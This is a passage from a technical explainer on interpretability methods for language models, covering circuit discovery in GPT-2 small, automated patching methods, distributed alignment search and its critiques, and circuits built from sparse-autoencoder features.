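The importance of the subject's last token has held up better. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rules also have their strongest effects at this token in GPT-J, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. However, the layers involved varied with the form of the rule. In GPT-J, effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for specific instances. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) studied SpiritLM, a speech model built on Llama 2. They found the familiar pattern for written prompts and a much weaker, more diffuse one for spoken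 prompts.

The role of MLPs is less general. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that attention in the earliest layers contributed more to factual recall than MLPs did in Qwen-based models. Zhang and Nanda's comparison showed that even in GPT-2 XL, the sharp MLP peak depended on using noise.

### A circuit for picking the right name

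Causal tracing finds important locations in a network but doesn't explain how they work together. To explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small more fully, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces the behaviour. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average logit difference between the two names was 3.56. One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

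Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Signal the repetition by way of the word after the first "John" |
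| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The final "to" | Do the work of the name movers when those are ablated |

They found most of these groups by path patching, starting at the output and working backwards. The replacement values came from sentences with three names, all different. First, they replaced each head's output only along its direct path to the logits. Doing this to any one of three heads greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59.

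Wang and colleagues checked whether the heads copy names by calculating what each would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name movers.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". An attention head sets its weights by matching a query from the current position against a key from each position, then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. They patched the paths from every earlier head to the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to "John". They found the duplicate-token and induction heads by patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, and the previous-token heads by patching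 the paths into the induction heads' keys.

Wang and colleagues also investigated what information the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. When they changed the signal about where the first "John" appears, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore mostly pass on the name's position rather than the name itself.

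### Negative heads and backup heads

The first round of path patching identified the two negative name movers because replacing either one raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The backup name movers were harder to find, because they do little in a normal run. Wang and colleagues discovered them while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three name movers at once, setting each to its average over the sentences with three names, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated, found other heads that now affected the output directly, and selected the eight strongest. Four of these had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Wang and colleagues suggest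 that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

A search that tests heads one at a time can easily miss such backups. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, too many to test routinely, and the number grows rapidly with set size. Wang and colleagues could avoid that search because they already believed the name movers had the same function, so their discovery depended on a partial theory of the mechanism. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who re-analysed the circuit in 2026, say that such hypothesis-guided searches are no longer standard practice.

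Researchers usually test a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. The 26-head circuit kept 87%. But a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads did about as well, so measuring faithfulness did not reveal that those heads were missing. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups, affected both similarly. But a targeted search found sets whose removal left the circuit's logit difference up to 3.09 away from the model's, a gap close to the full model's normal logit difference of 3.56.

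The account also leaves out the MLPs, although the model could not do the task when Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP after the first. Even so, their explanation that the model relies on repetition to rule out "John" led them to predict that repeating "Mary" would confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

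### Automating the search

A search like this one takes many rounds of patching, which the Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) algorithm of Conmy and colleagues automates. ACDC works backwards from the output to the input. For each edge, it substitutes the counterfactual value and measures how far the model's output probabilities move from those of the full model. If they move no further than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge before testing the next one.

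In one test, GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges included all five types of component in the known circuit. There are far more edges than pairs of heads because the count includes MLPs and embeddings, and treats each head's query, key and value as separate inputs.

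ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. It did poorly on two tiny transformers built to run known programs, yet recovered their circuits perfectly when the researchers used zeros as replacement values. With the logit difference as its measure, it missed the negative heads in the circuit for names, which is understandable because removing a harmful head improves the measured performance. With its usual measure, it recovered them only when the threshold was very small.

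ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests, whereas edge attribution patching, the gradient method of Syed and colleagues, needs only three passes in total. The gradient method ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, so it can also keep heads that harm performance. Its results matched circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC's did in two of the three tasks Syed and colleagues tested. But in a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by actual patching.

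Edge attribution patching is faster than ACDC because it doesn't test each edge in the partly pruned network. Suppose that heads $A$ and $B$ supply the same signal and either one is enough, so the output is $Y = \min(A + B, 1)$. Both heads are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Replacing either head alone leaves $Y$ at 1, and both gradients are 0 because the sum is past the point where $Y$ stops rising. Edge attribution patching therefore scores both heads at 0 and may discard both, which leaves a circuit whose output is 0. If ACDC tests $A$ first, it removes $A$ because $Y$ stays at 1. It then tests $B$ with $A$ gone and keeps $B$ because $Y$ falls to 0. The resulting circuit works but omits $A$, and testing in the reverse order would have omitted $B$ instead.

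Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The combined method moves the whole input from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one in five steps and averages the gradients. In the example above, the exact average gives each head a score of ½, so both are kept. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the combined method found circuits at least as faithful as those from edge attribution patching alone, though circuits from real patching were sometimes more faithful. Circuits from both gradient methods overlapped heavily with reference circuits even where their faithfulness differed, so overlap is a poor substitute for running the circuit and measuring what it does. Syed and colleagues recommend using edge attribution patching first and then running ACDC on the remaining edges.

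### What does a located component represent?

The main problem with this approach is that the same component can do different things on different inputs, and faster searches don't solve it. Researchers first described induction heads, for example, as heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "Vernon Dursley" appears earlier in a text, they help complete "Durs" with "ley". In the circuit for names, the same kind of head supplies a pointer to a position. Path patching would have given the same score either way, so Wang and colleagues had to design further experiments to compare the two signals.

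The problem is greater for an MLP layer, which contains thousands of neurons and helps recall many facts. Causal tracing can show that the layer matters for "Seattle" without showing which part of its output represents the city. Testing single neurons doesn't solve this, because most are polysemantic. ACDC also leaves the interpretation to the researcher. If a search traced the refusal about the lights to a single head, replacing that head's output would show that the refusal depends on it, but not whether the head carries the word "kill", a judgement that the request is harmful, or both.

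## Naming a variable first and then locating it

Some researchers start with the explanation instead of the component. They name a variable, such as whether a request is harmful, or write down a short algorithm with several variables. Then they look for the part of the activations that plays each variable's role and test each candidate by intervening on it.

The main advantage of naming a variable first is that the researcher can predict what the network will output when the variable's value is changed, and an experiment can show that the prediction is wrong. The variable also doesn't have to correspond to a single head or neuron, since it may be spread across thousands of them. And the researcher decides what a positive result would mean before running the experiment, whereas a search over components can end with a head that still needs interpreting.

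### Erasing what a probe finds

The simplest version adds a causal test to a probe. Mueller and colleagues describe an early example from 2018, in which Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe and then used its gradients to edit the network's activations. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, the researcher erases the property from the activations (a step generally called concept erasure) and checks whether the model's predictions change.

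If a linear probe reads the concept along a direction $w$ of length 1, erasure subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

A second probe may still find the concept along another direction, so researchers often repeat the step until no linear probe beats chance.

Erasing the probe's direction may not be the same as erasing the concept. Suppose one coordinate of an activation represents harm and another represents the word "kill", and the two always occur together in the probe's training data. The probe cannot separate them, so it learns the direction (0.71, 0.71). The activation for "How do I kill the lights?" is (0, 1), and erasing the direction changes it to (−0.5, 0.5). A refusal score that depends only on the word falls from 1 to 0.5, and one that depends only on harm falls from 0 to −0.5. Both fall by 0.5, so the researcher cannot tell from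 the drop which of the two matters.

Erasure can also miss a real cause, because later layers may use a form of the concept that linear probes don't detect. As with other ablations, the output may change only because the activations are abnormal. Even a clean result shows only that the information matters, because erasure involves no prediction about what the network should output if the variable took a different value.

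### The same swap in an algorithm and a network

That prediction comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes the theory as a common language for interpretability. The simple model is the researcher's algorithm, and the detailed one is the network. An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network.

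Researchers test the alignment with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching carried out on both the algorithm and the network. They pick a base input and a source input, run the algorithm on the base input, and set one variable to the value it has on the source input. They then do the same to the aligned part of the network. If the alignment is right, the algorithm and the network give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these interventions on which the two outputs match.

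Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two neurons. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad \text{true if } h_1 + h_2 > 1.8.$$

The network is right on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second input in another, then checks that both are 1. Suppose the researcher aligns the first variable with $h_1$. The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). In the algorithm, the swap changes the first variable from 0 to 1, so the answer becomes "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, and the network's answer is "false".

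One such failure refutes the claim that $h_1$ is exactly the algorithm's first variable. But the network and the algorithm agree on 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source, an accuracy of 94%. These accuracies mean little without a baseline, because always answering "false" would score 75%.

The algorithm is correct, but the alignment is wrong. The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back gives $0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 = x_1$. If the researcher swaps that combination instead of $h_1$, the two models agree every time.

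Mediation analysis is the special case in which the algorithm has one intermediate variable. Take the chain in which $X$ determines $M$, and $M$ alone determines $Y$. In the algorithm, giving $M$ its value from $x'$ must produce the output for $x'$, so the network should satisfy

$$Y(x, M(x')) = Y(x').$$

Under the earlier definitions, this makes the direct effect zero and the indirect effect equal to the total effect. A mediation study uses the same patched run but measures how far the output moved, without requiring it to reach a particular answer.

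### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, the researcher doesn't know the rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer and token position, and the number $k$ of dimensions that the variable may occupy. For each pair of inputs, the network's activations are $h_b$ on the base and $h_s$ on the source. DAS multiplies both by a rotation matrix $R$, copies the first $k$ coordinates from source to base, and rotates back:

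$$h' = R^\top\big[P R h_s + (I - P) R h_b\big].$$

Here $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The network then finishes its run from $h'$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer, added up over many pairs. Gradient descent adjusts only $R$, and the network's own weights stay fixed. With $k = 1$, the swap moves the activation along a single direction $v$:

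$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v.$$

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and computes whether both pairs are equal or both are unequal. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS's first-layer alignment for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately had an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.73 for the best alignment to groups of neurons. These accuracies are for the pairs used in training. Accuracy stayed near 0.50, or chance, for a rival algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object. This algorithm also solves the task perfectly, so the network's answers alone could not have ruled it out.

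A perfect score still doesn't guarantee that the researcher has named the variable correctly. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second scored 1.00. But when they trained a second rotation inside the subspace they had found, the subspace split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The network was representing both words there, which had looked like a representation of the relation between them. The equality variable in the small network did not split this way.

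### The price-range task in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompts asked Alpaca to say yes if an item's cost fell between two given amounts and no otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly and looked for the algorithms' variables in seven of the model's 32 layers.

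| Algorithm | Variable to swap | Best interchange accuracy | Baseline with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

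One pair of prompts shows how the predictions differ. The base prompt has a price of \$1 and a range of \$2 to \$7, and the source prompt has a price of \$9 and a range of \$3 to \$8. The correct answer to both is no. Under the left-boundary algorithm, the swap sets "above the lower limit" to true, which is its value in the source. The base price is already below its own upper limit, so the answer should change to yes. Under the midpoint algorithm, the swap moves the midpoint to \$5.50. The base price is \$4.50 away from it, more than half the width of the base range (\$2.50), so the answer stays no. Swapping the whole range also leaves the answer at no.

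Wu and colleagues trained a separate rotation for each algorithm, so the scores compare how well the network can be made to behave as each algorithm predicts. The first two algorithms are compatible, since the second only adds detail to the first. Their variables were easiest to find in the middle of the network, a few tokens after the price, and then again at the final token. The method, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to use for each variable. Successful alignments used 5–10% of the activation space.

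A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million adjustable numbers and might overfit, so Wu and colleagues tested whether the alignments held in new conditions. A rotation trained with one price range worked equally well with another, at about 0.95. Accuracy was 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. They also ran the search on an untrained LLaMA with random weights. Its best score was 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and its score fell to zero in every transfer test. These controls are the strongest part of the evidence because they rule out many alternative explanations that the main score does not.

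### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a swap in a subspace can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three activations, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The value of $x$ reaches the output through $h_3$. The first activation varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

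The direction halfway between the first two is $v = (0.71, 0.71, 0)$. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along $v$ changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. Swapping $h_3$ should also give 5, but here $h_3$ has not changed. The swap takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected activation and transfers it to the dormant one.

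Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the sentence's two names comes first. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and that layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task.

| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
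|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the whole MLP slightly improved the model's performance. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this MLP's hidden layer are disconnected, meaning they cannot affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream a safer place to search, and checked the direction they found there against the known circuit. They also show that patching one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit of its weights. An edit can therefore work through a dormant path in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which may explain why edits succeed in so many layers.

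Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as showing how networks represent information. Their first argument concerns the test in the third row of the table, which removes the disconnected part of a direction. When they apply this test to $h_3$ in the toy network, only 20% of the effect remains, even though everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal.

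That calculation shortens the direction without rescaling it to length 1. Patching along a direction normally requires rescaling, and with it the direction keeps its whole effect. But the misleading direction also keeps its whole effect with rescaling, and keeps 40% without it. So neither version of the test separates the two directions in the toy network, where only one combination of activations reaches the output. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since a change of axes can reverse the roles. They add that such a change in GPT-2 would require mixing activations from different components.

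The more practical disagreement is about measurement. Wu and colleagues take flipping 4% of answers to mean that the search found nothing. They note that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently provides half of the shift matters even if it never flips an answer alone.

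Wu and colleagues applied DAS to single heads in layer 8 and found 0% accuracy for each, compared with about 48% for the attention output as a whole. They infer that the heads carry the name's position jointly. That may be right, but a head that changes the logits without flipping the answer would also score 0%.

Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction could simply make the model repeat the source's answer, and would probably not work on other facts. Both groups would reject the MLP direction in GPT-2, Makelov's because it relies on a dormant path and Wu's because it rarely changes the answer. Testing a direction on new inputs shows whether it works beyond the pair it was trained on, but might not expose a dormant path, which can behave consistently across inputs.

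### Must the alignment be linear?

DAS looks for variables along straight directions, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replace the rotation with any reversible function and prove that almost any algorithm then fits almost any network. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
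- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some activation in each layer.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second assumption. If an activation identifies the input exactly, a flexible enough function can compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The function then contains the algorithm, and the network only needs to be able to produce the output.

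Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions on the name task, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear alignments reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples, even in models with random weights that could not do the task. Linear alignments came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's performance did.

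The proof guarantees only that a perfect alignment exists, not that one can learn it from limited data or that it works on unseen inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the alignment it constructs as extreme overfitting. But their experiments used unseen examples of the same kind, so ordinary held-out testing is not a sufficient defence. The untrained LLaMA failed harder tests in which the prompts changed, but Wu and colleagues used a rotation in those tests, so the failure is not evidence about non-linear alignments.

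The same problem arose with probes, where a powerful classifier could learn the task itself. Sutter and colleagues say that researchers never settled how much complexity to allow a probe, and they see no principled way to settle it here. Keeping the alignment linear makes a high score informative, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly. A linear search may miss a variable stored non-linearly, and a search flexible enough to find it may find any variable, whether or not the network uses it.

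### What the researcher must supply

For this kind of search, the researcher must specify an algorithm, the value of each variable on every input, and the answer that each swap should produce. The researcher also chooses where to look and which alignments to allow. For the refusal about the lights, the algorithm might be "refuse if the request is harmful or contains the word 'kill'". The researcher must already suspect that the word matters to propose this algorithm. The prompts must separate the two variables. With "How do I poison my neighbour?" as the source and "How do I dim the lights?" as the base, swapping the harm variable should cause a refusal, and swapping the word variable should not. With "How do I kill the lights?" as the source, the predictions reverse.

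In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues hold that a perfect score identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. They don't treat a failed search as proof that the structure is absent. The variable may be stored non-linearly, or training may have stopped at a poor rotation, so they ran each search three times and kept the best result. The model's mistakes also lower the score when the algorithm doesn't predict them. The midpoint's score of 0.70 is therefore evidence against a linear midpoint variable at the layers and tokens they searched. It is weaker evidence about whether Alpaca computes a midpoint elsewhere or in another form, and the method scores only algorithms that researchers propose.

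## Mapping activations onto features before searching for causes

A researcher who has no algorithm to propose can still search the network's components, but may find a head or an MLP layer whose role is unclear. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) try to avoid both problems by first rewriting each activation as a combination of learned features and then searching for causes among those features.

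### The argument for features first

Marks and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

- A network's components, such as heads and neurons, usually respond to several concepts and are hard to interpret.
- Researchers can find more interpretable directions by using labels or a hypothesised algorithm, but only if they can guess the mechanism in advance.
- To explain mechanisms that nobody guessed, researchers therefore need units that are finer than heads or layers, and a way to find them without labels.

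Machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of neurons and SAE features from Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers and 70 million parameters, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. Among the 30 neurons and 30 features with the largest estimated effects on a grammar task, neurons averaged 30.2 and features 62.3. For a task of classifying biographies, the corresponding averages were 36.0 and 81.5.

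This comparison put neurons at a disadvantage, because Marks and colleagues count any single coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with the axes. The raters also didn't assess attention heads. The circuit for names in GPT-2 small shows that people can interpret heads, though only with many experiments for each behaviour.

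According to the preprint, supervised methods "demand that researchers begin with the answer". The version published in 2025 says only that these methods fit a model's internals to hypotheses that researchers specify, using data that researchers curate. The milder wording is more accurate, because researchers who use distributed alignment search begin with a list of possible answers, and the results can count against a hypothesis.

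Marks and colleagues also used curated data to study grammar, in the form of pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. These pairs specify the behaviour to explain but not the mechanism behind it, whereas an alignment search requires researchers to specify both.

The conclusion depends on both premises. A search over components doesn't need a hypothesis either, so if heads and neurons were easy to interpret, nobody would need features to find an unsuspected mechanism. Even if both premises hold, an SAE may not supply the right units. The wording changed here too, from identifying "the correct" unit of analysis in the preprint to "an appropriate" one in the published version. Learned dictionaries have their own defects, and a person still has to work out what each feature means after the search.

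### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate list of numbers. Ordinary autoencoders often use a short list, which forces them to compress the input. In a sparse autoencoder the list can be much longer than the input, but only a few of its numbers can be nonzero at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) motivate this design in *Position* by explaining that a large body of text covers many concepts, but any one sentence involves very few.

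The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature activations $f$, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets both matrices and the offsets $b$ and $c$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $v_i$ of one feature, so $\hat{h}$ is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is. The error term $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$ is the part of $h$ that the features don't reconstruct.

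Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first part penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to zero. The feature directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by making every direction longer and every activation smaller.

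Suppose an SAE has learned three features, which are the directions for music, violence and lighting from the earlier superposition example. Suppose also that it uses these directions in both its encoder and its decoder, and that its offsets are zero.

| What is active | Activation | Music | Violence | Lighting | Reconstruction | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0) |
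| Violence and lighting | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |

The SAE rebuilds a single concept perfectly. When violence and lighting occur together, half of the activation ends up in the error term.

The penalty also makes active features look weaker than they are. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss in the first row is 0.1. If the SAE gave violence an activation of 0.95 instead of 1, the reconstruction would be slightly worse, but the loss would fall to 0.0975. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps the $K$ largest feature activations, setting the others to zero. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero, and leaves those above it unchanged.

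Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs on Pythia-70M's embeddings and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, and was trained on about 2 billion tokens. Some features stop activating during training, so every 25,000 steps the researchers reset those that had been inactive for a long time. In the trained residual stream SAEs, between 54 and 108 features were active on an average token. Across all the SAEs, the features accounted for between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations. For Google's larger Gemma-2-2B model, the researchers used publicly available JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 features each.

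### Naming the features

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, a person looks at the texts on which the feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. Early SAEs for a one-layer language model had features that people described as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". Marks and colleagues also showed raters which tokens became more or less likely when the feature was ablated, which is evidence about what the feature does as well as when it is active.

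There are too many features to label by hand. Peng and colleagues describe a way to automate the labeling. A language model reads some texts on which a feature is highly active and some on which it isn't, and proposes a concept that the texts in the first group share. To check the label, a language model marks which texts in a sample contain that concept, and researchers measure how well these marks match the feature's activations.

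A feature's label may be readable but wrong. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. A researcher who relied on these labels could mistake a grammar circuit for one about politics.

Training an SAE is also purely correlational. The loss measures how well the features rebuild the activations and doesn't depend on how the model uses them, so, as with probes, claims about causes have to come from later interventions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that features get their meaning from the causal chains they are part of. It traces singular and plural from prompt tokens through SAE features to the choice of verb.

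The connections drawn between interpretable features may not be causal. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that learns circuits among SAE features and assumes that causes come earlier in the computation than their effects. Some of the circuits capture spurious correlations, and some paths appear to run from effect to cause.

### From features to a circuit

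Marks and colleagues build a circuit from SAE features in six steps.

**Rewrite the activations.** They replace each activation in the model with an equal sum:

$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon.$$

The error term makes the equation exact, so the model's output doesn't change, but each feature is now a separate variable that a researcher can alter.

Every feature and every error term is a possible node in the circuit. On prompts built from a template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes, because each position has a consistent role across prompts. On ordinary text, each feature is a single node, and its effect is the sum of its effects over all positions.

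**Estimate the indirect effects.** For two prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", the output measure compares the log probabilities of "is" and "are". Let $g$ be the gradient of that measure with respect to the activation $h$. Attribution patching then gives these estimates:

$$\text{feature } i \approx \big(f_i(x) - f_i(x')\big)\,(v_i \cdot g), \qquad \text{error term} \approx \big(\varepsilon(x) - \varepsilon(x')\big) \cdot g.$$

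The sum of these estimates over all features and the error term equals the attribution patching estimate for the whole activation. The SAE therefore only divides up this total, and a different SAE could divide it differently.

In Pythia, attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps. This method can handle many nodes at once if none is downstream of another, so the compute required grows with the network's depth, not with the number of features.

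Marks and colleagues average each node's effect over the prompts and keep the nodes whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold. Even before this step, features with the same activation on both prompts score zero. Even so, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which repeats the method on Gemma-2-2B using only residual-stream SAEs, reports between 10,700 and 31,100 features with non-zero scores per example. It also holds the error terms at their clean values, while Marks and colleagues treat them as possible causes alongside the features.

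They then add the edges, scoring each one as in path patching but with a gradient estimate instead of the actual experiment. For example, suppose node $u$ is 2 higher on the clean prompt, each unit of $u$ directly adds 0.5 to node $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 3 to the output measure. The edge from $u$ to $d$ then has an effect of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. They remove weak edges using a separate threshold.

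A person labels each remaining feature by reading the texts that activate it. This doesn't work for an error term, which is a whole vector containing whatever the features fail to capture, so Marks and colleagues infer its role from its position in the circuit.

When researchers have no counterfactual prompt, they estimate the effect of setting a node to zero. Zero has a clearer meaning for a feature than for most activations, because a feature is zero on most inputs. But a value of zero can still be abnormal in a context where the feature is usually active.

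### Choosing a verb to match its subject

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb should be "does" rather than "do", because the subject is "athlete". They used four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject, as it would after "The parents". In the other three, the verb comes inside a relative clause, after a relative clause, or after a prepositional phrase, as it would after "The secretaries near the cars".

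They measured faithfulness on pairs of prompts they hadn't used to find the circuits, with average values for the ablated nodes. If $m$ is the average output measure, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" is the model with every node ablated. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, about 500 nodes accounted for most of it, compared with about 50,000 neurons for half. The size of this advantage is now in dispute, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that neurons can match SAE features on this task.

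The original numbers also need two qualifications. The test excludes the first third of the network, because nodes in early layers tend to handle specific words, and the words in the test prompts differed from those used to find the circuits. More importantly, the nodes include error terms. A neuron is one number, but an error term is a vector of hundreds of numbers or more, which could carry information about singular and plural.

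Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the comparison unfair and repeated it without the error terms. Removing the error terms for attention and MLPs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. So the features alone don't give a compact explanation of the whole behaviour.

Marks and colleagues found stronger support for the features by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network running. Removing only a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even when all the error terms stayed in place. Achieving the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. At least some of the features are therefore necessary for the behaviour, and the error terms can't make up for their loss.

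For sentences in which the verb follows a relative clause, a stricter threshold left a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia, small enough to label by hand. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and they influence the verb by two routes. In one, they promote matching verb forms in general. In the other, features that detect relative clauses and prepositional phrases help move the information about the subject to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb.

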